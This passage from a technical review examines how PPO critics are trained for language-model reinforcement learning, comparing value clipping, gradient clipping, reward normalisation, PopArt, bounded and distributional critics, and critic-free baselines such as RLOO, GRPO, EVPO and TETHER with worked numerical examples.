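But a smaller learning rate reduces the noise without the bias that clipping causes. An unclipped critic that moved halfway to each outcome would have about the same total error as the one with ε = 0.2, and one that moved a tenth of the way would have an error of 0.11. A smaller learning rate would also correct large errors more slowly, so there is still a trade-off between lag and noise.

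The bias is smaller in real batches. Suppose a batch contains ten outcomes from the same state, three of them successes, and the old prediction is 0. The successes stop raising the prediction once it passes 0.2, while the failures keep lowering it, so the prediction settles at 0.2. In the next batch the band extends to 0.4, and the prediction can settle at the correct value, 0.3. The bias is therefore serious only if individual outcomes can move a prediction past its band. This may happen when a critic makes many passes over a small batch and starts to memorise it, but is unlikely when the critic takes a few small steps on a large batch.

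Clipping is easier to justify when the targets are bootstrapped. If no prediction moves by more than 0.2 in one batch, the changes in the predictions can't move the next batch's targets by more than 0.2, so clipping limits the feedback from the critic to its own targets. Clipping doesn't have this benefit with Monte Carlo targets, which many recent systems use, because they don't depend on the critic's predictions.

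### How the practice reached RLHF

The 2017 PPO paper fits the critic with ordinary squared error, and value clipping appears only in OpenAI's code. Engstrom and colleagues list it among nine such additions, along with scaling the rewards, annealing the learning rate and limiting the size of the gradient. The reward scaling divided each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, so returns had a roughly standard size and a fixed ε was less arbitrary than it looks now.

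OpenAI's first RLHF code clipped the value function in the same way, and Hugging Face traced the relevant lines back to the earlier PPO program. The RLHF code also normalised the reward model's scores. TRL's PPO trainer, which cites that code as a reference, still clips the value loss by default and keeps the same threshold, with ε at 0.2 for both the policy and the critic. Users now have to normalise the reward model themselves if they want to.

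### Tests on simulated robots

Engstrom and colleagues ran the first careful test. They took four of the nine additions (value clipping, reward scaling, weight initialisation and learning-rate annealing) and trained agents with all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d. For each combination they chose the best learning rate from a grid and ran five random seeds. They found that reward scaling, annealing and initialisation each had a significant effect and were necessary for the highest rewards, but didn't report the same for value clipping. This is weak evidence that clipping has no benefit, since they compared the distributions of rewards by eye and didn't estimate the size of clipping's effect.

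The same paper shows why value clipping could stay in use for years without anyone testing it separately. PPO with the usual additions scored 3,292 on Walker2d, compared with 2,735 for a bare version. An engineer who used all the additions together would have seen a clear gain, whether or not value clipping contributed to it.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, with more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They varied the settings in groups, and the group that contained value clipping also included the method of estimating advantages, λ, the type of value loss and the learning rate. They drew random combinations of these settings and ran each with three seeds. They compared the options for each setting by the 95th percentile of their scores, which approximates the performance achievable by tuning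 everything else. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, and they advise against it.

The study's scores average an agent's returns over the whole of training, so a method that slows the critic loses points even if the agent ends up equally good. This makes the scores suitable for judging clipping, which slows the critic. The study's results with the Huber loss suggest bias as another possible cause. This loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, also did worse than squared error on all five robots. Like clipping, it reduces the influence of distant targets. With a threshold of 0.2 and a success probability of 0.3, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.09 rather than the mean of 0.3, even with unlimited data. Both methods therefore move predictions away from the mean and toward the median, which could explain why both did badly, although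 the study didn't test this.

These results carry over to RLHF only in part. The robots earned rewards throughout an episode, their networks were small and trained from scratch, and Engstrom and colleagues' critics went over each batch ten times. A language model's critic usually takes far fewer steps, so clipping acts less often and could do less harm in RLHF. The scale of the rewards could instead make the harm larger, since reward-model scores can lie many clipping thresholds away from the critic's first predictions.

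### Tests on language models

Zheng and colleagues tested value clipping in PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and a learned preference reward. They sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on them in batches of 32, so clipping could act from the second gradient step. They combined it with different ways of scaling and clipping the rewards and advantages, and found that operations on the advantages conflicted with operations on the value function. Two combinations converged. One scaled the rewards and clipped the value loss. The other normalised and clipped the rewards and advantages but did not clip the value loss.

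PPO for RLHF can train stably with or without value clipping. The two combinations differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell what clipping contributed to either. The researchers also stopped many of these runs early, once they had seen enough to compare the methods, and they warn that a rising reward doesn't guarantee better responses. They advise against mixing such modifications, but their final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips the rewards and also clips the value loss, which is similar to the first combination but not identical.

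More recent work with critics doesn't settle whether value clipping helps. The comparisons by Yang and colleagues described earlier concern the critic's warm-up, its learning rate and the reward, and none isolates value clipping. A direct test in RLHF would keep the reward model and everything else fixed, take several gradient steps per batch, and compare no clipping with thresholds of, say, 0.2, 1 and 5 standard deviations of the returns. It would measure the effect on the critic by explained variance against the observed returns, and the effect on the policy by human judgements of the responses.

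### Limiting the length of the gradient instead

The maximum length c that most programs set for the critic's gradient g works by rescaling:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

This limits the whole step, whereas value clipping works on each prediction separately. It also applies from the very first step on each batch, when value clipping has no effect.

The difference between gradient clipping and value clipping is clear when one response has a much larger error than the others. Suppose two responses have errors of 3 and 0.1, and their hidden vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so the responses change the weights in separate directions. If each response's gradient is its error times its hidden vector, the combined gradient has a length of about 3. Clipping that length to 1 shrinks both gradients to a third, so the second response contributes 0.033 instead of 0.1, even though its error was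 small. EasyPPO's smaller mini-batches limit this side effect. Value clipping would leave both gradients unchanged at first. Once the first response's prediction had moved by 0.2, that response would stop contributing, while the second would still contribute its full gradient.

Gradient clipping can also affect the policy. OpenAI's PPO code limited the combined gradient of the policy and the critic to a length of 0.5. If the policy's gradient has a length of 0.3 and the critic's has a length of 4, clipping multiplies both by about 0.12, which shrinks the policy's to less than 0.04. Large critic errors or unscaled rewards can therefore slow the policy's learning. Clipping the two networks' gradients separately avoids this.

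Gradient clipping also introduces bias. In the example with one outcome per batch, the prediction would move equally far after a success or a failure if the limit were tight, as it does with value clipping. The bias should be much smaller with many responses in a batch, because the program clips their average gradient, to which each rare success has already contributed more than each common failure.

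Experiments support gradient clipping more than value clipping, though the effects are small. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that gradient clipping helped slightly and that the exact limit hardly mattered. In Zheng and colleagues' RLHF runs, different limits gave similar results. A likely reason is that Adam largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the gradients, so the limit matters mainly when a gradient is unusually large. The gradient limit is therefore much less sensitive to the scale of the reward model's scores than the value-clipping limit ε is.

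## Does normalising the target or changing the critic's output help?

A clipping threshold of 0.2 can work well with one reward model but slow the critic's learning with another, because reward models use different scales. Putting the rewards on a standard scale can prevent such problems, as can building the critic so that it can only predict plausible values.

People use the word "normalisation" for four different operations. In the table, each mean and standard deviation comes from whatever data the program normalises.

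| Operation | Formula | When it happens | Effect on the critic's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the reward scale | r′ = gr + b | Once, before PPO | Changes its units once |
| Rescaling rewards by current statistics | r′ = (r − m)/s, or r/s | In every batch | Moves it whenever m or s changes |
| Normalising the critic's target | R′ = (R − μ)/σ | Inside the critic's loss | Changes the critic's internal units only |
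| Normalising advantages | A′ = (A − Ā)/σ_A | Before the policy's update | None |

### Fixing the scale before training

Hugging Face describes how OpenAI's first RLHF code set the reward model's scale. The program sampled responses from the pretrained language model, scored them, and computed the scores' mean μ_D and standard deviation σ_D. It then set

g = 1/σ_D and b = −μ_D/σ_D

so that those responses had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, then g = 0.5 and b = −1.5, and a raw score of 6 becomes 1.5. The code did this both before and after training the reward model.

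With a fixed scale, the critic's target moves only when the policy's results change. If PPO raises the average score from 0 to 1, the average value should also rise by 1. But a single g and b can't remove the per-prompt offsets. In the earlier example, offsets with a standard deviation of 2 and within-prompt differences with a standard deviation of 1 give a total variance of 5. After rescaling, scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.45.

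### Rescaling with current statistics

Many programs standardise rewards separately in each batch. Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and the policy passes 20% of the time. The batch mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a pass becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2.0 and a fail becomes −0.5. Once the policy passes 80% of the time, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.4, so a pass becomes 0.5 and a fail becomes −2.0.

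If the policy passes half the time from a particular state at both stages, that state's normalised value falls from 0.75 to −0.75. The critic then has to change a correct prediction even though the pass rate from that state is the same. A state whose pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 with the batch average keeps a normalised value of 0. Batch normalisation therefore removes the target movement caused by improvement that all states share, but adds movement at states where the policy improves more or less than average.

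Batch statistics also jump by chance from one batch to the next. In normalised units, the batch mean has a standard error of 1/√B for B independent responses, which is 0.18 for 32 responses and 0.04 for 512. This error shifts every target in the batch by the same amount, so averaging over the batch doesn't reduce it. Running statistics pool many batches, so the target drifts slowly instead of jumping.

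### Reward whitening

OpenAI's code also "whitened" the per-token rewards in each mini-batch. It standardised them and then added the mean back:

r′ = (r − m)/s + m

In Hugging Face's example, nine rewards range from 1.2 to 2.0 with a mean of 1.6. Whitening changes 1.2 to 0.05 and 2.0 to 3.15 but leaves the mean unchanged.

Adding the mean back looks like a way to keep the general level of reward, but it does little when most tokens have no reward. The formula rearranges to

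r′ = r/s − m(1/s − 1)

so the program deducts m(1/s − 1) from every token, including those that earned nothing. Suppose responses average 300 tokens, final scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, and there is no KL penalty. Then m is 0.0033, s is about 0.08, and each token loses about 0.04, which is 0.003 on the reward model's own scale. A response with 100 extra tokens would have to score about 0.3 higher to earn the same return. With a mean score of −1, extra tokens would earn a bonus instead. OpenAI's style tasks avoided this side effect because the policy always sampled 24 tokens. Dividing by s without subtracting m avoids it at any length.

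Whitening also changes the target's scale during training, because s depends on the average score. With 24-token responses and scores with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean score from 0 to 2 lowers the multiplier 1/s from 4.9 to 2.2. OpenAI's code normalised the advantages as well, which cancels a common factor before it reaches the policy, but the critic still had to fit targets whose scale was changing.

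### A fixed scale for terminal tasks

Yang and colleagues rejected batch statistics because, they argue, the critic can learn only if its target means the same thing from step to step. Their reward is the number of checks that the agent's work passes, divided by 20 for every task and every batch. They chose 20 after counting the checks in all 15,000 training tasks, and it lies near the ninetieth percentile. Dividing by the largest number of checks passed in the current batch would give ten passes a reward of 0.5 when the best response passed 20 checks, but 0.29 when the best passed 35.

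Dividing by each task's own number of checks would also give a stable scale, but passing 10 checks out of 20 would then earn the same reward as passing 2 out of 4. With the common divisor, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues wanted to reward the greater amount of work, although this makes the reward vary more between tasks. They argue for the fixed scale but don't compare it with a batch-based one, so their results don't show how much it helped.

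### Tests with a preference reward

Zheng and colleagues used a learned preference reward, so their tests are closer to ordinary RLHF. They first tried the reward scaling from OpenAI's PPO code, which Engstrom and colleagues had found necessary for the best results on simulated robots. Training went much the same with and without it. One possible reason for the different results is that a robot's returns can reach the thousands, while a reward model's scores are often only a few points, which leaves less for scaling to correct.

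Normalising and clipping the rewards had a clearer effect:

r′ = clip((r − m)/s, −δ, δ)

This made training more stable than in plain PPO. With a larger δ, the policy changed more and reached a higher reward in the second half of training, though its responses were not necessarily better. Even at δ = 0.3, the policy's drift from the reference policy and the other warning signs kept increasing, and the researchers expected the policy to collapse if training continued.

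If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.3 clips 76% of them, so the reward mostly indicates whether a response scored above or below average. Clipping steadies the critic's target, but it also removes the policy's incentive to pursue extreme scores, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. These experiments can't separate the two benefits.

### PopArt

Rescaling the rewards affects the policy as well as the critic. PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), changes only the units in which the critic works. The critic's output layer produces a normalised value n, and the program converts it back with running estimates of the targets' mean μ and scale σ:

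V = σn + μ

The loss compares n with (R − μ)/σ, while the advantages use V, in the original units.

Updating μ and σ would by itself change every prediction. Suppose the layer outputs 0.5 with a mean of 0 and a scale of 1, so the critic predicts 0.5. If the statistics change to a mean of 1 and a scale of 2, the same output would mean 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2. PopArt therefore rewrites the layer's weights w and bias b at the same moment:

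w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The layer now outputs (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25, so the prediction is still 2 × (−0.25) + 1 = 0.5. Because the layer is linear, one rewrite preserves the predictions at every state.

The benefit comes from Adam, which at the start of training moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the error is. If a value head has 2,048 weights, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and hidden values of about 1, one step can move a prediction by about 0.02. The head alone then needs about 25 steps to go from 0 to 0.5 and about 250 to reach 5. A real critic moves faster because the layers below also learn. In the earlier lag calculation, the best speed α did not depend on the reward scale. With Adam, keeping the same α on a larger scale requires a higher learning rate or a normalised output, whose steps grow with σ.

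When PopArt updates the normalisation, it preserves all of the critic's predictions, including the wrong ones. If a new reward model scores a prompt 2.8 points higher, PopArt leaves the critic's prediction 2.8 points too low, and the critic has to learn the difference from new targets. PopArt would also have little to correct if the engineer had already scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1.

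Zhou and colleagues mention PopArt as related work, but none of the language-model experiments described here, including theirs, tests its value in RLHF. A simple test would multiply a reward model's scores and β by the same factor (0.1, 1 or 10), keep the learning rates fixed, and compare critics with and without PopArt.

### Normalising the advantages

Many PPO implementations standardise the advantages within each batch. They compute the critic's targets from the unstandardised advantages, so the critic's regression stays the same and only the policy's update changes.

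Qi and colleagues argue that this operation keeps training from converging. As the policy nears its best performance, the advantages shrink and the updates should too, but dividing by σ_A scales the advantages back up. With pass-or-fail rewards and an accurate critic, σ_A is √(p(1 − p)) at a success rate of p, so the division doubles the advantages at p = 0.5 and multiplies them by about 10 at p = 0.99.

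The problem is even worse when a batch has no failures, which happens in 36% of batches of 1,024 responses at p = 0.999. If λ = 1, the advantages in such a batch differ only because the critic's predictions differ. If those predictions have a standard deviation of 0.005, normalisation multiplies the differences by 200, and the policy trains on the critic's small errors as if they were differences in quality.

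In a small test, Qi and colleagues got about the same training reward with and without normalisation. With normalisation, though, the normalised advantages grew during training and overfitting hurt the AIME 2025 score more. When they restored normalisation in a run on about 40,000 problems, performance fell modestly. They suggest that training had not gone far enough to show the full effect.

However, Adam also scales up gradients that stay small for a long time, so removing normalisation may not make the updates fade as much as the argument implies. Removing it should matter more when the size of the advantages varies from batch to batch, because Adam's running averages don't cancel these differences.

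Subtracting the mean advantage can correct for a critic that lags behind the policy, though Qi and colleagues also object that it can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. If every prediction is 0.1 too low, every advantage is 0.1 too high at λ = 1, and subtracting the mean removes the error. With an accurate critic, the mean is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little.

Yang and colleagues also leave their advantages unnormalised, arguing that normalising would erase the differences between tasks that their reward preserves. This is only partly right, because dividing a whole batch by one number keeps the ratios between tasks in that batch but changes how much the batch counts relative to others.

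In RLHF, a batch with almost no spread is less likely, because a reward model usually gives different scores even to good responses. Normalisation should therefore amplify noise less. But if the KL penalty is in the policy's loss, normalisation doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty when σ_A halves, so the policy can drift further from the reference policy. The relative weight doesn't change if the penalty is in the reward, because the division then scales both.

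### Keeping predictions inside the reward range

A conventional critic ends in a linear layer, which can output any number. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a prediction of 1.5 must be wrong, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. BPCO, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, rules out such predictions by passing the layer's output z through an arctangent:

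V = R_min + (R_max − R_min)(1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

For rewards between 0 and 1, z = 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, z = 1 gives 0.75 and z = 10 gives 0.97. The prediction can approach 0 or 1 but never go outside that range. The prediction that minimises expected squared error is still the mean.

In the small test, with λ = 0.99 for both networks, the linear critic made predictions well outside the range and training was unstable. With the arctangent, the training reward approached 1. Bootstrapping may explain part of this gain, because one extreme prediction also distorts the targets of earlier tokens. Keeping every prediction in range keeps the targets in range too.

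The bound also helped when the critic trained on Monte Carlo targets. In the run on the larger set of problems, removing it slowed the rise in reward and lowered the AIME 2025 score. The critic also received the reference answer as input, and the paper reports no repeated runs, but the comparison changed only the critic's output. Out-of-range predictions could still enter the advantages directly because the policy's λ was below 1.

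A bounded critic recovers slowly from a confident mistake. The slope of the prediction with respect to z is 1/(π(1 + z²)), which falls from 0.32 at z = 0 to 0.003 at z = 10, so if the critic predicts 0.97 and the response fails, the error has little effect on z. The logistic function, a more common way to bound an output, has a slope of 0.00005 at z = 10. This may be a reason to prefer the arctangent, though Qi and colleagues don't compare the two.

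### Predicting a distribution over bins

*Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's single number with a set of probabilities. Its method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range of possible returns into equal bins with centres z₁, z₂ and so on. The critic gives each bin a probability pᵢ, and its prediction is the average

V = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ

GAE receives only this average, so the policy's update works as in ordinary PPO.

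To make a training label, the program centres a bell curve of width σ on the observed return and measures how much of its area falls in each bin. These shares, rescaled to add up to 1, are the target probabilities qᵢ. If the bins are 0.25 wide, σ is 0.25 and the return is 1, the bins centred on 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 get about 6%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 6%. The critic then minimises the cross-entropy:

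L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

This loss limits the influence of extreme returns without the bias that value clipping introduces. The gradient with respect to each bin's raw output is pᵢ − qᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. Over many returns from one state, the loss is lowest when each pᵢ equals the average of qᵢ. The critic then predicts the mean return, provided the smoothing leaves each label's mean unchanged.

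The paper suggests two other mechanisms that it calls plausible, without claiming that they fully explain the gains. First, a single-output head can pass a gradient to the layers below in only one direction per example, while a head with many outputs can combine many directions. Second, smoothing keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, where they respond very little to changes in the raw outputs.

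The comparison covers several critic outputs, using a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards. The one-hot critic puts the whole label in one bin, and the two-hot critic splits it between the two nearest bins. The two-bin critic predicts only pass or fail. The table gives averages over five contests.

| Critic's output | Average accuracy (%) | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
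|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

HL-Gauss did best on both measures. It also raised average accuracy from 15.33% to 17.18% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on the search task Search-R1.

But some of HL-Gauss's gain over the ordinary critic may be due to chance. With pass-or-fail rewards and λ = 1, every return is exactly 0 or 1, so one-hot and two-hot labels should be almost identical. Their average accuracies still differ by 2.69 points, nearly as much as the 2.86 points between HL-Gauss and the ordinary critic. Training runs could differ that much by chance, and the table doesn't include the spread across runs. The gains on other models and tasks make it less likely that chance explains the whole improvement.

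The researchers also checked the critics against success rates estimated from 256 continuations per state. HL-Gauss had a 19.4% lower Brier score, a squared-error measure for predicted probabilities. The difference was largest at states where the policy was more likely to fail than to succeed. There, HL-Gauss scored 0.121 and the ordinary critic scored 0.296.

The paper also emphasises that HL-Gauss made the advantages more symmetric. On AIME 2024, the ordinary critic gave failed responses an average advantage of −0.597 and successful ones +0.227, while HL-Gauss gave about −0.46 and +0.46. But symmetry alone doesn't show that a critic is accurate. At a success rate p, an accurate critic's average advantage for failures is p/(1 − p) times as large in magnitude as for successes, so the two magnitudes match only when half the responses succeed.

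We can calculate each critic's average prediction from the same figures, because the advantage at λ = 1 is the reward minus the prediction. The ordinary critic predicted 0.773 on average for successes and 0.597 for failures, a gap of about 0.18. HL-Gauss predicted 0.542 and about 0.46, a gap of about 0.08. By this measure, HL-Gauss was worse at telling good responses from bad ones, and it was better calibrated because its average prediction was closer to the average reward.

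HL-Gauss PPO had mixed results as a baseline in the EasyPPO comparison by Zhou and colleagues. It beat ordinary PPO on Search-R1 by about as much as in *Start Classifying*, but was slightly behind on AIME 2024 and further behind on FrontierCS, where its policy collapsed. These were single runs, so the results may be partly due to chance. The collapse still matters for RLHF because FrontierCS gives graded scores, as a reward model does, while the mathematics tests of HL-Gauss used only two reward values.

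### What if the scores have no known range?

Both the arctangent and the bins require the engineer to choose a lowest and a highest return in advance, which Qi and colleagues list as a limitation of BPCO. Programs that check answers and judges that mark responses against a rubric give scores within a known range. A reward model trained on comparisons has no built-in limits, and PPO keeps pushing its scores upwards. In Qi and colleagues' rubric experiment, BPCO's critic helped the policy learn faster than the baseline critic did and reach a slightly higher final reward, but the comparison also removed advantage normalisation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

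An engineer could set the critic's range by scoring the original model's responses and adding a margin. If the margin is too small, the critic will misjudge the policy's best responses. For example, if the range ends at 4 and responses begin to score 6, the arctangent critic still can't predict more than 4. Each update pushes z higher, where the arctangent's slope is smaller, so the critic will be slow to react if scores later fall. A critic with bins can't distinguish a return of 6 from one of 8.

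Returns near the edge of the range are also a problem for bins. In the earlier example, if the last bin is centred on 1, the program cuts off the part of the bell curve beyond it. After rescaling, the label for a return of 1 has a mean of only 0.86. Too wide a range is less harmful. With 101 bins from −20 to 20, each bin is 0.4 wide, but the critic can still predict values between the centres by dividing its probability among several bins.

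Clipping the scores to ±δ, as Zheng and colleagues do, guarantees that they stay in that range. But responses that score above δ all get the same reward, so training doesn't push the policy toward the best of them. Dividing by a fixed number doesn't guarantee a range of 0 to 1. In Yang and colleagues' reward, for example, a response that passes 35 checks gets 1.75.

A KL penalty in the reward makes the limits on the critic's output harder to set. In the illustration with β = 0.05 and a KL of 5 nats, the total penalty averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.16. To cover penalties up to two standard deviations above the mean, the lower limit would have to be about 0.6 below the lowest score. This margin grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If the penalty is moved into the policy's loss, the critic's range doesn't have to allow for it.

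Changing the range during training is harder for these critics than for a linear one. If the upper limit of an arctangent critic rises from 4 to 8 and the lower limit stays at 0, an output of z = 0 represents a value of 4 instead of 2. PopArt can adjust a linear critic's last layer to keep its old predictions, but no adjustment to the linear layer can restore all of an arctangent critic's predictions, because the arctangent is not linear. An engineer who replaces the reward model would therefore have to set new limits before retraining the critic.

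## When does a critic help, and when is it better to do without one?

The remedies so far all try to make the critic more accurate. An engineer can also drop the critic and use the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes critic-free methods as the dominant practice. Whether they are the better choice depends partly on how good the critic is, which is hard to measure.

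### Testing a critic

Explained variance is the test that needs the least extra computation, since the training program already has the returns and the predictions. As explained earlier, the calculation should use observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets, and it should first subtract each prompt's average when the reward comes from a reward model.

Even a perfect critic scores below 1, because it can't predict the luck in a single response. Let σ²_value be the variance of the true values across states and σ²_noise the average return noise. The highest possible explained variance is

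σ²_value/(σ²_value + σ²_noise)

Suppose rewards are pass-or-fail, and half the states have a value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The limit is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. A score of 0.3 would be excellent here, but poor on a task where the prompt almost determines the outcome.

Venkatraman and colleagues point out that at λ = 1, explained variance is also the share of the advantages' variance that the critic removes. If the gradient's noise falls in proportion, a critic with an explained variance of 0.36 reduces that noise as much as making the batch 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as large would.

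The last token allows a stricter check without extra work. Almost no randomness remains there, so the true value is the reward, and a perfect critic would score close to 1. In one mathematics run by Wei and colleagues, an ordinary critic reached only 0.53 at the last token after step 100, and it often failed to distinguish correct finished answers from incorrect ones.

For earlier tokens, researchers can have the policy finish the same partial response many times and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction. With n continuations, this method overestimates the critic's squared error by Var(G | s)/n on average. If the reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and n = 16, the overestimate is 0.016, which is noticeable next to the error of 0.051 that Shan and colleagues measured for their critic with 16 continuations.

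In 2018, in work later published as *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO agents on simulated robots and compared the critics' predictions with values estimated from far more data. The critics predicted their training targets well, even on new data, but predicted the true values poorly. Subtracting their predictions still made the gradient less noisy, though by much less than subtracting the true values would have.

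Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models. On mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, PPO's critic often estimated the expected return poorly, and it was barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic's estimates with ones computed from fresh continuations sampled at intermediate steps of each solution. VinePPO requires more sampling, but it outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, which suggests that more accurate value estimates help the policy.

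Later tests with repeated continuations showed the same problem in ordinary critics, including the value flattening described earlier. HL-Gauss and SP³O reduced the measured error but didn't remove it.

A third test is to estimate the true policy gradient from a very large sample and check how closely gradients from ordinary batches point in the same direction. This captures both the noise that a critic removes and any bias it adds when λ is below 1. The test requires many episodes. Wei and colleagues used about two million per checkpoint, even for small simulated control tasks.

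### When a critic is worse than a constant

A bad critic can make the advantages noisier than a constant baseline would. *EVPO* derives the exact boundary for λ = 1. Let σ²_critic be the variance of the critic's errors. If these errors are unrelated to the return noise, the advantages have a variance of σ²_noise + σ²_critic with the critic, and σ²_noise + σ²_value with a constant baseline. Substituting both into the definition gives

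explained variance = (σ²_value − σ²_critic)/(σ²_value + σ²_noise)

Explained variance is negative exactly when the critic's errors vary more than the true values do. In the example above, a critic with an error variance of 0.15 has an explained variance of (0.09 − 0.15)/0.25 = −0.24 and raises the variance of the advantages from 0.25 to 0.31. Return noise brings explained variance closer to zero but never changes its sign.

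To test whether bad predictions cause bad training, Pan, Liu and colleagues added random noise to a trained critic on the game FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased, and collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10, about 20 times the typical size of the values.

The method, also called EVPO, computes explained variance at every step for each prompt's group of responses. If it is positive, the policy's update uses the critic. Otherwise the update uses the group's average reward. The critic keeps training in both cases, so the method needs as much memory as PPO. The table gives the best success rate during training, in per cent, on two puzzle games, an online shopping task and competition mathematics, all with verifiable rewards. The "best other method" column also includes two more methods, one with a critic and one without.

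| Task | PPO | GRPO | Best other method | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 45.5 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 61.1 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 25.2 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 41.6 |

Each score comes from 512 attempts, 16 on each of 32 tasks. Even if the attempts were independent, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the lead on mathematics could be due to chance. The lead on Sokoban is far too large to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. Higher thresholds led to a collapse late in training, when the policy needed the critic, and lower ones slowed early training.

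Explained variance can't detect a constant error in the critic's predictions, so *EVPO*'s rule can give noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time and the critic explains 10% of the variance between responses, but all its predictions are 0.3 too high. Explained variance is positive, so the rule picks the critic. The mean squared advantage is then 0.225 + 0.09 = 0.315, compared with about 0.25 for the group average. The rule also uses a response's own reward to choose the baseline for that response, which can bias the update slightly.

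A better critic may also fail to improve the policy. In learning-rate experiments by Yang and colleagues, explained variance rose from −39 in one run to +0.11 in another, but the reward stayed flat. If the returns varied equally in both runs, the variance of the advantages fell by a factor of about 45. They recommend tracking task completion and held-out scores separately from explained variance.

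### Using other responses as the baseline

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the method proposed in *Back to Basics*, samples K responses to each prompt. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other K − 1:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1)

GRPO includes the response's own reward in the average r̄ and usually divides by the group's standard deviation σ_r:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ_r

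Suppose one of four responses passes. RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and gives each failure −0.33. GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation, gives 0.75 and −0.25. Including a response's own reward in the baseline only multiplies every advantage by (K − 1)/K, so it doesn't change the direction of the update.

A group baseline can't lag behind the policy, because the same version of the policy generated all the responses. It needs no warm-up, and any constant offset in the reward model's scores for a prompt cancels when the baseline is subtracted. Its noise is also modest. With K responses per prompt and a pass rate of p, the RLOO baseline has a variance of p(1 − p)/(K − 1), so at p = 0.5 its standard error is 0.19 with 8 responses and 0.13 with 16. With 16, the mean squared advantage is only 7% higher than it would be with the prompt's exact value as the baseline. But for a fixed batch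 size, going from 8 responses to 16 halves the number of different prompts.

The main weakness of a group-average baseline is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a solution has an 80% chance of success until a wrong step cuts it to 10%, but the policy recovers and gets a reward of 1. If the group average is 0.5, every token gets +0.5, including the wrong step. With an accurate critic and λ = 1, the wrong step gets only +0.2 and the start of the recovery gets +0.9. The wrong step's advantage becomes negative only if λ is low enough for the drop in the critic's estimate, from 0.8 to 0.1, to outweigh the final reward.

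Yang and colleagues tried GRPO on their terminal tasks before choosing PPO. GRPO solved 51.7% of the benchmark at both step 10 and step 20, and its training reward showed no trend. PPO rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, but over more than 100 steps, so this isn't a comparison after equal training. The researchers' practical objections to GRPO are stronger. It samples K responses to one task where PPO could use K different tasks, and it has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which can take very long when agents work for hundreds of turns.

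They also object that a group with identical rewards produces no gradient. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if the policy almost never solves a task, an accurate critic predicts a value near zero, and at λ = 1 the failed responses also get advantages near zero.

### Mixing the two baselines

Venkatraman and colleagues combine the group average and the critic instead of switching between them. Their method, TETHER, uses the baseline

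b = (1 − ρ) × (average of the other rewards) + ρV

The program starts with ρ = 0, then uses least squares to find the ρ whose mixture best predicts the returns. The mixture can be more accurate than either the group average or the critic alone. For example, if the group average has a mean squared error of 0.10, the critic's is 0.05 and their errors are uncorrelated, the best ρ is 2/3 and the mixture's mean squared error is 0.033. Each batch uses a ρ fitted only to earlier batches, which avoids the bias in EVPO's rule.

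In tests with 4-billion-parameter models and two or three seeds per task, TETHER earned more reward than an ordinary critic on all four tasks. Compared with using the group average instead of a critic, it did better on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, about the same on predicting program behaviour, and worse on Sudoku. All the methods used the same number of responses, but the comparison doesn't account for the extra computation needed to run the critic.

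### Why the answer depends on batch size

Wei and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of PPO and GRPO, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They explain the results through the direction of the gradient, since optimisers such as Adam largely ignore its length. Two numbers describe each method. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so c = 1 means that the direction is unbiased. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With B responses in a batch, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is roughly

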